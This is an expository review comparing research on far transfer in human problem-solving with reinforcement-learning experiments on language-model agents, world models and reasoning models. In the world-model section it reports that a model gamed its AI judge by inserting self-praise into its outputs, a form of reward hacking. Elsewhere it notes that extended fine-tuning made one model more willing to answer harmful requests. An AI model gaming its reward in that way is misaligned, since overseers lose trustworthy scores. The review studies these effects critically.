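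In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) tested whether people need to compare two stories to benefit from them or only need to read both. They also tested whether the benefit would last once people had moved on to something else. This is a fairer test of far transfer, because people who read a story and then get a puzzle in the same session may well suspect a connection.

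| Preparation | Time before the problem | Solved without a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stories, not compared | None | 16% | 74% |
| Two stories, compared | None | 47% | 68% |
| Two stories, compared | 30 minutes on an unrelated study | 11% | 71% |
| Two stories, compared | One week | 7% | 47% |
| Three examples, guided comparison, reworded problem | One week | 74% | 91% |

Comparing the stories nearly tripled the rate of unprompted solutions when people got the problem immediately afterwards. It made no such difference to the total solved after a hint, so it seems to have helped people notice the parallel rather than apply it. When people first spent half an hour on a questionnaire for a different study, the unprompted rate fell to 11%, about what Catrambone and Holyoak would expect from people who had read no story. Most people could still use the stories when told to,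 so they had not forgotten them.

The last row shows that people can overcome this obstacle with help. Without guidance, they had often compared the wrong things, such as the presence of a hero in both stories. Catrambone and Holyoak therefore asked specific questions, such as why it mattered that the soldiers all arrived at the same time. They also added a third example and reworded the radiation problem to mention the rays reaching the tumour "all at once". After a week and a change of task, 17 of 23 students found the solution unprompted.

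That is the most impressive result in this line of work, but it comes from 23 people and one puzzle, and the design can't show which change mattered most. The wording clearly helped. In an earlier experiment with the same guided questions, some people tried the problem at once and others after half an hour on another task. Across both groups, 53% of those who got the reworded problem solved it without a hint, compared with 18% of those who got the original version. Outside a laboratory, there is usually nobody to reword a problem so that it resembles something the solver already knows.

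Stating the principle also helps, provided people have examples too. In a 1983 experiment with 143 students, about 40% of those who read and compared the two stories solved the radiation problem without a hint. When each story ended by stating that many small forces from different directions can have the same effect as one large force, about 62% did. The principle helps much less without examples. When people saw only a diagram of converging arrows, which they took to be part of a memory test, 7% solved the problem. Pedone (2001) notes that failing to recall or notice the parallel was a major obstacle with diagrams as well as stories.

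Comparison can help even after someone has learned the original example. People who have studied a single story are more likely to recall and use it if they compare two new, unsolved problems that share its structure. Solving the two problems separately doesn't have this effect. According to Novick and Holyoak (1991), using an analogy successfully may also give people a more abstract idea of that kind of problem, which should make the next one easier.

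### School subjects and statistics

Two sets of studies suggest that this isn't peculiar to puzzles. In 1989 Miriam Bassok and Keith Holyoak looked at students who had learned one of two topics that use nearly the same mathematics. The algebra topic was arithmetic progressions, in which a quantity grows by the same amount at each step. The physics topic was motion with constant acceleration, in which speed grows by the same amount each second:

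$$a_n = a_1 + (n-1)d \qquad\qquad v = v_0 + at$$

$$S_n = \frac{a_1 + a_n}{2}\,n \qquad\qquad s = \frac{v_0 + v}{2}\,t$$

On the left, $a_1$ is the first term, $d$ the constant increase, $a_n$ the $n$th term and $S_n$ the sum of the first $n$ terms. On the right, $v_0$ is the starting speed, $a$ the acceleration, $v$ the speed after time $t$ and $s$ the distance covered. The sum is the average term multiplied by the number of terms, and the distance is the average speed multiplied by the time.

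Students who had learned the algebra usually recognised that their method would work on the physics problems, but students who had learned the physics almost never applied their method to the algebra problems. The two topics share the same structure whichever is learned first, so structural similarity alone can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that algebra courses present a formula as something that applies to savings, rows of seats or anything else, while physics courses tie it to moving bodies and units such as metres per second, which teaches students that the content matters.

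Statistics is another subject that applies to many kinds of content. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are a more reliable guide than small ones. Some people learned the formal rule, others saw how to apply it to example problems, and others did both. Each lesson made people more likely to use statistical reasoning on everyday problems, and the combination worked best. People who saw examples of only one type of problem improved as much on the other types as on that one.

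Fong and colleagues also tested transfer to a new context, where the readers of two stories had failed. They phoned introductory statistics students at home for what appeared to be a survey about sports. Students called near the end of the course reasoned better about some of the questions than those called near the beginning. Catrambone and Holyoak cite this work and the algebra study as evidence that teaching abstract rules along with examples can produce substantial unprompted transfer.

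The gain becomes more specific to the trained field with time. In a later experiment by Fong and Nisbett, people learned the law of large numbers from examples in either sports or ability testing. Immediately afterwards, they did equally well in both fields. Two weeks later, they did better in the field they had trained in, but still did better than untrained people in the other. Statistics may also be unusually favourable to transfer, because people already have a rough sense that small samples can mislead, and the lessons could build on it.

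### Breadth

People who have seen a principle in only one setting can't easily tell which features of that setting matter. If the irrelevant features change from one setting to the next, the ones that stay the same stand out. This is the usual explanation of why varied practice helps, and it implies that breadth works partly by helping people abstract the principle.

In a 2022 review, Limor Raviv, Gary Lupyan and Shawn Green found that more varied practice usually makes early learning slower and less accurate, but later improves performance on new cases. This pattern appeared in research on language, motor skills, visual categories and other subjects. Researchers kept rediscovering it because different fields had given it different names. The review distinguishes several meanings of "variety", including the number of examples, how much they differ, the range of situations in which they occur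 and the order in which the learner meets them.

In a 1978 experiment, Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth had one group of eight-year-olds practise throwing beanbags at a target three feet away, while another group practised at two feet and four feet. On a final test at three feet, the second group threw more accurately, although they had never practised at that distance. But the test was still within the range of distances they had practised. Much of the evidence for varied practice likewise shows that it helps people with new versions of a task, which is near transfer. It is weaker evidence that varied practice helps with dissimilar tasks.

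Because broader practice slows learning at first, a teacher who judges a course by how quickly pupils master its exercises will tend to prefer narrow practice, even where broader practice would help the pupils more later.

The story experiments offer some evidence on whether varied examples help far transfer. Among people who did not compare what they read, 16% of those given two relevant stories solved the radiation problem unprompted, against 25% of those given one, a difference well within chance for groups of about 20. After a hint, the totals rose to 74% and 30%. The second story seems to have helped people apply the solution once they knew the stories were relevant, but not to notice the relevance themselves. Variety alone may therefore leave people with useful knowledge that they don't use unless prompted.

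The best demonstration that broad practice can speed up learning itself comes from monkeys. In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow published experiments in which eight monkeys worked through more than 300 problems. In each problem, a monkey had several tries at choosing between two new objects, one of which always had food under it.

The first choice in each problem could only be a guess, so the second choice showed how much the monkey had learned from a single try. On the early problems, second choices were not much better than chance, and the monkeys improved gradually over several tries. By the end, they were right on well over 90% of second choices. They had learned to stick with the first object if it had food under it and to switch if it didn't. Harlow called this ability a "learning set" and described the animals as learning to learn.

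Harlow's monkeys show what escape velocity would look like on a small scale. Each new problem needed less practice than the last, until one try was enough. But although the 300 pairs of objects varied in appearance, every problem had the same form, so the strategy the monkeys had learned would solve any of them. Escape velocity requires learning to get faster on new kinds of task too, with different rules and different ways of getting feedback.

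### Expertise

Experts might transfer more because they see problems differently from the start. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had recently taken a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems that looked alike, such as those with springs or blocks on slopes. The doctoral students grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy, even when one involved a slope and another a spring.

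If memory works as Holyoak and Koh suggest, someone who sees a problem as a case of energy conservation should be more easily reminded of other such cases, whatever objects they involve. *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories* notes that success often depends on representing a problem as an expert would, and tests whether comparing problems helps people learn the categories experts use. Expertise may thus come partly from comparing many problems over the years.

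In 1988, Laura Novick used mathematics problems to test transfer more directly than sorting tasks do. People with more mathematical skill were more likely to reuse a method when two problems shared a structure but looked different. Less skilled people were more easily misled when problems looked alike but needed different methods. Expertise therefore seems to increase useful transfer and reduce negative transfer, at least within the expert's own subject.

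Research on chess suggests that this advantage is closely tied to the subject. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed players a board for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. With positions from real games, a chess master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Later studies with more players found that masters do keep an advantage on random boards, but it is far smaller than their advantage on real ones. Masters remember familiar arrangements of pieces and don't have better memories in general. This fits the finding that chess lessons produce no measurable general benefits in studies with active control groups.

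People who change careers sometimes give a more hopeful account. Grotzer and Forshaw, in *How Next Level Learning Enables A More Powerful Vision for Transfer*, describe a fashion designer who became an airline pilot and believes that sewing shaped her approach to flying. Both jobs involve controlling a complex machine and adjusting to the fabric or the weather. These parallels may be real, but a person looking back can find similarities between almost any two jobs, and nobody knows how quickly she would have learned to fly if she had never sewn. Grotzer and Forshaw also stress that transfer is not automatic and usually needs support, and that habits from an old job can be hard to unlearn when they don't fit the new one.

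### Which condition has the best support?

The strongest evidence is for abstraction, particularly when people draw a principle from several examples and someone directs their attention to what the examples share. Researchers assigned people to different kinds of preparation and then tested them on problems from another field, and the differences between groups were often large. The main weakness is that much of this work uses the same medical puzzle and a few dozen students at a time. The experiments on statistical reasoning partly make up for this because they cover many everyday problems, and the telephone survey tested people in a setting far removed from the lesson.

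Breadth ranks second. There is more evidence for it, from more fields, but most of that evidence concerns new versions of a practised task. Where breadth has helped people with dissimilar problems, they usually also had help finding the common principle, or a hint to use it.

Of the factors that might make far transfer more likely, expertise has the weakest evidence. Researchers can't randomly assign people to spend ten years becoming physicists, so some of the difference between experts and novices may have existed before the training. The studies also mostly test experts within their own subject. Although they give good reason to expect a physicist to understand an unfamiliar physics problem, they provide little evidence that the physicist would learn law faster than anyone else.

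## How far does a skill trained in one environment carry in an AI agent?

To test how far a skill carries in AI agents, researchers can copy one model several times, train each copy in a different environment, and test every copy in all of the environments. The copies start with identical weights, so differences between them come from the training or from chance. Researchers can't do this with people, because nobody can rerun a physicist's career in law to see how much would carry over.

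Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did this with two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, which have about 3 billion and 7 billion weights (3B and 7B for short). They used reinforcement learning in five text-based environments:

- WebShop, the imitation online shop.
- SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine.
- TextCraft, a game about crafting items in the world of Minecraft.
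- ALFWorld, a simulated home in which the agent finds, heats, cleans and puts away objects.
- BabyAI, a grid of rooms in which the agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow ball".

Each agent tried every test task eight times. Its score is the average result on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the 7B model solved them before any reinforcement learning. They then trained some agents only on easy tasks and others only on hard ones. The table shows the 7B model's scores on hard test tasks.

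| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, practice on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60.1 points, which is 94% of the gain from practising on hard tasks. The figures for ALFWorld and BabyAI are about the same. Much of what an agent learns is probably how the environment works, such as which commands it accepts and where to look for things, and hard tasks require this as much as easy ones do. The agents also became more efficient. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model averaged 4.2 turns per task, down from 10.8.

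The share was lower in SearchQA, at about two-thirds. Knowing how to use a search engine may help less when the question is hard.

### Other environments

An agent that has learned the rules of one environment has to learn those of another from scratch. The next table shows how many points the 7B model gained or lost in each environment after training in only one of them. Bold marks the training environment.

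| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.2 |

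Averaged over the five rows, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3. The transfer ratios are therefore:

$$\text{7B: } \frac{3.44}{41.46} \approx 0.08 \qquad\qquad \text{3B: } \frac{3.33}{50.68} \approx 0.07$$

In other words, an agent that improved by 10 points where it trained typically improved by less than one point elsewhere.

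Even this small average depends heavily on which environments the researchers chose. About 60% of the 7B model's total held-out gain came from tests in BabyAI, where the model scored 67 before training. Without those tests, the average held-out gain falls from 3.4 points to about 1.7. A single row's ratio can also be misleading. The SearchQA row has the highest ratio, 0.40, largely because the agent improved so little at SearchQA itself.

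Some results are much larger than the average. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, apparently because the model learned to search better. In Xi and colleagues' records of the agents' actions, the untrained model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search box, which returned many irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and was better at finding them in long pages of results. Training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points, so transfer between two environments can depend on which one comes first, as it did for the students who learned algebra or physics.

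### When training makes an agent worse

The largest loss in the table is also in WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI shows at every step, and then failed to use valid actions in environments that don't provide one.

This may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because the 3B model trained with the same list and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Either the effect depends on the model, or training runs vary so much that one run of each isn't reliable evidence. Across both models, 12 of the 40 held-out scores fell. Many of the changes were small, and the test sets had only 90 to 400 tasks, so some declines are probably noise.

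Liu and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and found more consistent losses. They trained an 8B Llama model in WebShop, ALFWorld, the SciWorld laboratory or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. When training began with expert demonstrations, agents gained an average of 36 points in the environment where they trained. But all 12 held-out scores fell, by about 4 points on average, which gives a transfer ratio of −0.12.

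Part of this decline is forgetting, since the agents had recently been fine-tuned on examples from every environment except Sokoban. But Sokoban scores also fell, from 14.1 to between 9.0 and 12.0, and forgetting Sokoban examples can't explain that drop.

### Training in one environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in two environments in succession, using all 20 ordered pairs. Scores in the first environment fell by an average of only 2 points after training in the second. For example, an agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.3 in WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the TextCraft training.

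There is less evidence that the earlier training helped in the later environment. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the agent trained in both environments scored lower in the later one than an agent trained only there, and the average across all 20 pairs was 2.3 points lower. Xi and colleagues describe the agents trained in both as matching or exceeding the scores of those trained in the later environment alone, but that was true only of some pairs, such as TextCraft after WebShop (82.5 instead of 80.9). The earlier training may still have helped agents learn faster, which is what matters for escape velocity, but final scores don't show whether it did.

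Training in a second environment also did little for the three that remained unseen. Their average gain was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in a single environment. The order of training sometimes made a large difference. Agents that learned BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while those that learned them in the opposite order scored 25.0. Training in BabyAI also lowered performance when it came later. Adding it after TextCraft reduced the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

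Finally, Xi and colleagues trained one agent on a mixture of tasks from all five environments, and others on the five environments one after another. The two methods gave similar scores, and the mixture gave good results in every environment. This shows that one small model can learn several environments at once, but it doesn't measure transfer, because no environment was reserved for testing.

### A model that predicts its environment

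*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) reported much wider transfer from training on one kind of data. The trained system was a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an agent instead of acting in it. For example, when an agent types a command into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer, the world model has to write the output or error message that a real computer would return.

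The team started with a 35B model and used reinforcement learning on terminal data alone. Within 100 training steps, its predictions improved in all four text-based domains:

| Domain | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 | +14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | +11.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | +11.8 |
| Calls to other software tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | +5.0 |

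The average held-out gain was 9.4 points, so the transfer ratio was 9.4/14.2, or about 0.66. That is eight times the ratio for Xi and colleagues' 7B agents.

However, the tasks were more alike. In every domain, the world model read a record of past actions and wrote the next response, whereas an agent that moves from BabyAI to WebShop has to use different actions to pursue a different kind of goal. Terminal work and software engineering also overlap, since programmers run many of the same commands.

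The scoring may also have made the transfer look broader than it was. Another AI model scored each prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and the same five criteria supplied most of the reward in training. A model that learned what such a judge scores highly could improve its scores in every domain without knowing more about any of them. The Qwen Team had to guard against one version of this, in which the model inserted praise of its own output into its predictions.

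The model's earlier training matters too. The 35B model had been through extensive pretraining and general fine-tuning, but had never practised predicting environments. Its gains appeared within the first 10 steps, which is very little time to learn new facts about software or search engines, so the world-model training more likely taught it to apply knowledge it already had. A released model of the same family and size, also without world-model training, scored 46.1 on terminal predictions, almost as high as the trained model's 47.0. But the released model scored only 47.6 in software engineering and 26.0 in search, well below the trained model, so the training did more than bring a weak starting model up to the released model's level.

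Another experiment gives better evidence of far transfer. The Qwen Team trained the same starting model to predict single responses from environments in several domains, then used it as an agent without further training. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. It also gained between 9.0 and 11.3 points on three benchmarks in domains outside its world-model training. Predicting one response is quite different from completing a long task, but an agent can use predictions to reject a bad plan before trying it. When the agent explicitly predicted what would happen next in a terminal task, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

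### Larger agents

Surge AI, a company that builds training environments, has tested transfer in larger models that act as agents. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the 357B model GLM 4.6 to do customer support for a fictional seller of computer parts. The model gained 11.4 points on new tasks in that environment and between 2.0 and 7.4 points on four outside benchmarks. The largest outside gain was in customer service for another retailer, which is near transfer.

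Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested farther transfer in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained a 122B model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. Its success rate rose by 17.5 points on new office tasks, by 9.6 and 3.5 points on two outside tests of tool use, and by 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests the ability to repair and extend software. None of the office tasks involved software engineering, but the agent seems to have learned habits that helped with it. It ran formal tests of its code in 73% of attempts, compared with 38% before training.

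These results come from a company with a commercial interest in showing that its environments teach general skills. The office experiment was a single training run. It began with the model imitating 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, so reinforcement learning may not have caused all of the improvement. The test on new office tasks had only 40 tasks, of which the agent solved 4 before training and 11 after.

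| Experiment | Size | Gain where trained | Average gain elsewhere | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8B | +36.3 | −4.4 | −0.12 |
| Xi and colleagues | 3B | +50.7 | +3.3 | 0.07 |
| Xi and colleagues | 7B | +41.5 | +3.4 | 0.08 |
| Ritchie and colleagues | 122B | +17.5 | +6.3 | 0.36 |
| Mehta and colleagues | 357B | +11.4 | +5.2 | 0.45 |
| The Qwen Team (prediction only) | 35B | +14.2 | +9.4 | 0.66 |

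The two Surge AI agents' transfer ratios are four to five times as high as those of Xi and colleagues' 7B agents, mainly because the Surge AI agents improved much less where they trained. In WebShop, for example, Xi and colleagues' two models gained 58 and 73 points, probably in large part by learning how that shop works, which is of little use elsewhere. Outside their training environments, the Surge AI agents gained only 5 or 6 points, not far above the 7B agents' 3.4, so the higher ratios are weak evidence that transfer rises steeply with size. The outside tests also differed. Surge AI's agents trained on office or support work and were mostly tested on other tasks that use software tools, while Xi and colleagues' agents moved between shops, kitchens and grids.

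### What small models can show about frontier models

The small-model experiments show that an agent can master one environment through reinforcement learning yet barely improve, or even get worse, in others. Because these models' weights are public, other researchers can repeat the training and check the result. They can't do this with most frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

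A ratio from one small model may not apply even to another small model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B Qwen model and a 12B Google Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Xi and colleagues used only Qwen models, so part of their result may be specific to Qwen.

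Among small models, size seems to matter little for transfer. Xi and colleagues' ratio barely changed between 3B and 7B. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models of up to 32B with the same models before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains where the models had trained and fell by 3.2 points in others. The limits on transfer were similar across model sizes. These tests involved answering questions and writing code rather than acting in environments, and the pattern might not hold for much larger models.

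Frontier models also start with far more knowledge and have already practised in many environments, which could raise or lower the transfer ratio. Training in one environment might teach a frontier model to apply broad knowledge it already has, as it seems to have done for the world model, and the gains would then spread widely. But a model that already plans well and checks its work has fewer general habits left to learn, so a new environment might teach it little beyond that environment's rules. In that case, a frontier model could have a lower transfer ratio than a 7B model and still be much better at unfamiliar tasks.

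## Which training choices help an agent's skills transfer?

The experiments with the highest and lowest transfer ratios used different models, tasks and training methods, so comparing them can't show which of these differences affected transfer. Other experiments change one thing at a time, such as the training method, the environment, or whether the agent writes out its reasoning before acting. Some of these choices resemble conditions that help people transfer skills, though often only loosely.

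### Learning from examples or from attempts

To see whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning transfers better, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 public models that developers had tuned for mathematical reasoning. They compared the models with a transferability index, which starts from the average relative gain in a group of $n$ tests:

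$$\Delta R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{after}_i - \text{before}_i}{\text{before}_i} \qquad\qquad \text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other tests}}}{\Delta R_{\text{mathematics}}}$$

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its other scores by 10%, its index is 20. A model that improves at mathematics but gets worse at other things has a negative index. Models tuned with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than fine-tuned ones.

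These models also differed in their training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems, one by having it imitate a larger model's correct solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Each figure below averages four tests.

| Tests | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
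|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both transferred to other kinds of reasoning, with about equal indices of 86 and 84 by the formula above. (Huan and colleagues report 69 and 80, which are ratios of the plain average gains.) The methods differ mainly in the last row, where the index is −41 for fine-tuning and 29 for reinforcement learning.

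The index gives great weight to tests on which the model's starting score was low. One planning test, ACPBench, accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the relative gain in other reasoning after reinforcement learning, because the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. But when Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same starting model, the model scored 54.3 on ACPBench before any training. It could probably already plan, and the score of 10.7 may reflect how it worded its answers.

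Cheng and colleagues confirmed only part of the original result. Fine-tuning again did more damage than reinforcement learning, cutting the score for following instructions from 66.2 to 22.0. But reinforcement learning also lowered that score, to 59.6, whereas Huan and colleagues had found a slight gain. Some of the damage from fine-tuning may be superficial. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 42.2 to zero on one science test but rose from 42.4 to 56.1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The first test allowed answers only an eighth as long as the second did, so the model may have run out of space before it finished reasoning.

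### Why fine-tuning does more damage

Huan and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models. Each layer of a model represents the text it reads as a long list of numbers. The researchers reduced these lists to the two dimensions along which they varied most and measured how far the centre of the resulting points moved during training. On mathematics questions, it moved 8.5 units with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's choice of words less, and the words it did affect were often logical ones such as "but" and "so". Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning leaves most of the model's existing abilities in place.

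The internal measurements don't fully support this explanation. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the two models' internal shifts were almost the same size (36.9 and 38.2), although one model gained 7.5 points and the other lost 24.5.

Changes in the model's output may be a better guide. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers on the new task move from those it gave before training. Training on the model's own current attempts kept this distance small, and learning from failed attempts as well as successes was not the critical factor. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* likewise attributes transfer to training on the model's own output, whether or not the method is reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), however, a model fine-tuned on its own answers forgot more than one trained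 with reinforcement learning for a similar gain, possibly because those answers were generated before training began.

Fine-tuning may also have looked worse than reinforcement learning because the fine-tuned models saw fewer solutions. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning typically uses several attempts at each problem, while the fine-tuned model sees one solution. In their experiment, a 7B model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning improved from 33.8 to 43.8 on 12 tests of general reasoning. Fine-tuning on about 15,000 solutions helped less. With about 138,000 solutions, as many as the reinforcement learning model had tried, fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on a careful mixture of sources did better.

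The larger collection contained more of the rare ways to solve a problem, and the model used these more often on unfamiliar questions. This loosely resembles people comparing examples to find a principle, although people in those experiments compared different problems that shared one solution, while this model saw many solutions to each problem. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because 90% of the best mixture came from a model already trained with it.

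The length of training also affects transfer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass, the model had gained little in coding and science and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its coding score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its score for following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%, but it had also become more willing to answer harmful requests. Longer training doesn't always help transfer. When Hu and colleagues tracked a model during reinforcement learning on mathematics, its results in other domains got worse as its mathematics improved.

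### Choosing the environment

An agent's training environment also affects how much performance it loses in other environments. The table shows success rates for Liu and colleagues' agents that first learned from demonstrations, with the training environment in bold.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them yet | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
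| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Every held-out score fell, so the best training environment was the one that reduced those scores the least. Agents trained on the abstract Sokoban puzzle scored 13.0% in SciWorld's laboratory, while those trained in ALFWorld's simulated home scored 10.0%, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving around rooms and handling objects through typed commands.

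Liu and colleagues found two properties that might explain the ranking. One is how much information the agent has to read at each step, which they measured in characters. The other is how hard the tasks are to plan, which they measured by the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failure as 50 steps.

| Environment | Characters per step | Steps per attempt | Average change elsewhere, in points |
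|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

The two best environments are high on both measures, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld has less to read. But with only four environments, many other properties could explain the results equally well. The planning measure also partly reflects how often the agent failed, because failures count as 50 steps. Liu and colleagues found evidence against a simpler explanation, that agents lose more elsewhere when they gain more where they train. The ALFWorld agents had originally gained the most, at 60.6 points. When the Sokoban agents trained for twice as long, their gain in Sokoban rose to 68.4 points, but their average loss elsewhere was still smaller than the ALFWorld agents' (4.7 points against 6.7).

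They then tested directly whether the amount of information matters. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. This raised the held-out scores of the agents in the first table by about 2 points on average. The benefit was largest for agents trained in WebShop, whose ALFWorld score rose from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the 21.9% they had before training. Most of the other scores stayed below their starting level, so the added details mainly reduced the drop in scores that training caused.

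This resembles varied practice in people, since an agent gains nothing by relying on details that keep changing. But people who abstract a principle can often state it and explain why it works, and this experiment doesn't show that the agents learned anything that general.

Despite the Sokoban result, agents, like people, do seem to benefit when two tasks have a similar structure. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes 4B agents trained in six negotiation environments, two of them about agreeing a price. Training in one of these two raised the score in the other from 0.174 to 0.491, and the reverse raised the score in the first from 0.318 to 0.502. These were the largest gains between any two environments. ALFWorld and SciWorld, however, may share less structure than their descriptions suggest.

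### Reasoning before acting

Liu and colleagues' agents normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. When the researchers turned this off, some agents did even better in the environment where they trained but worse in others. Without written reasoning, agents trained in Sokoban gained 60.7 points there instead of 35.7, but they scored only 9.2% in ALFWorld instead of 20.0%. Agents trained in ALFWorld succeeded in WebShop only 1.0% of the time, instead of 30.5%.

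Liu and colleagues think that agents trained without written reasoning learn shortcuts that work only in one environment. That is plausible, but these agents also had to act without reasoning in the final test, so part of the difference may come from the test rather than from what they learned.

The earlier fine-tuning, which covered every environment except Sokoban, also affected how much the agents forgot during later training. After training in Sokoban, the fine-tuned agents' WebShop score fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the score of agents without the fine-tuning fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. But after training in WebShop, the fine-tuned agents' Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other agents' score stayed at about 12.5%. The smaller drop in WebShop is better described as protection against forgetting than as far transfer.

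Training an agent to predict what its actions will do is a closer parallel to teaching people a principle, such as refraction. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, trained a 1.5B agent to predict what it would see next while it practised in ALFWorld. Its success rate was 77.9%, compared with 70.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers shuffled the actions and results so they no longer matched, the rate was 72.2%, so most of the benefit came from learning what actions cause.

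An agent that had learned to predict had a success rate of 10.8% in WebShop, which it had never practised, compared with 5.7% after ordinary training in ALFWorld. The untrained model had scored 11.3% when prompted to reason before acting, so learning to predict may have preserved an ability that ordinary training would have damaged, rather than produced far transfer. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports more general benefits. Agents that learned from the results of their own actions did better on unfamiliar versions of tasks than agents that only imitated experts, and they stayed ahead after later reinforcement learning.

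### Steps that puzzles and mathematics share

Logic puzzles and competition mathematics look different, but both often require trying an idea, checking it and giving it up if it fails. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 7B model could learn these steps from puzzles and use them in mathematics. They fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to four kinds of puzzle, then used reinforcement learning on the same kinds. Neither stage included mathematics problems, although the model had learned mathematics earlier. They then tested the model on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 tries at each.

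| Training | Problems solved at least once | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|
| None on puzzles | 16% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 23% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 29% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36% | 3.2% |

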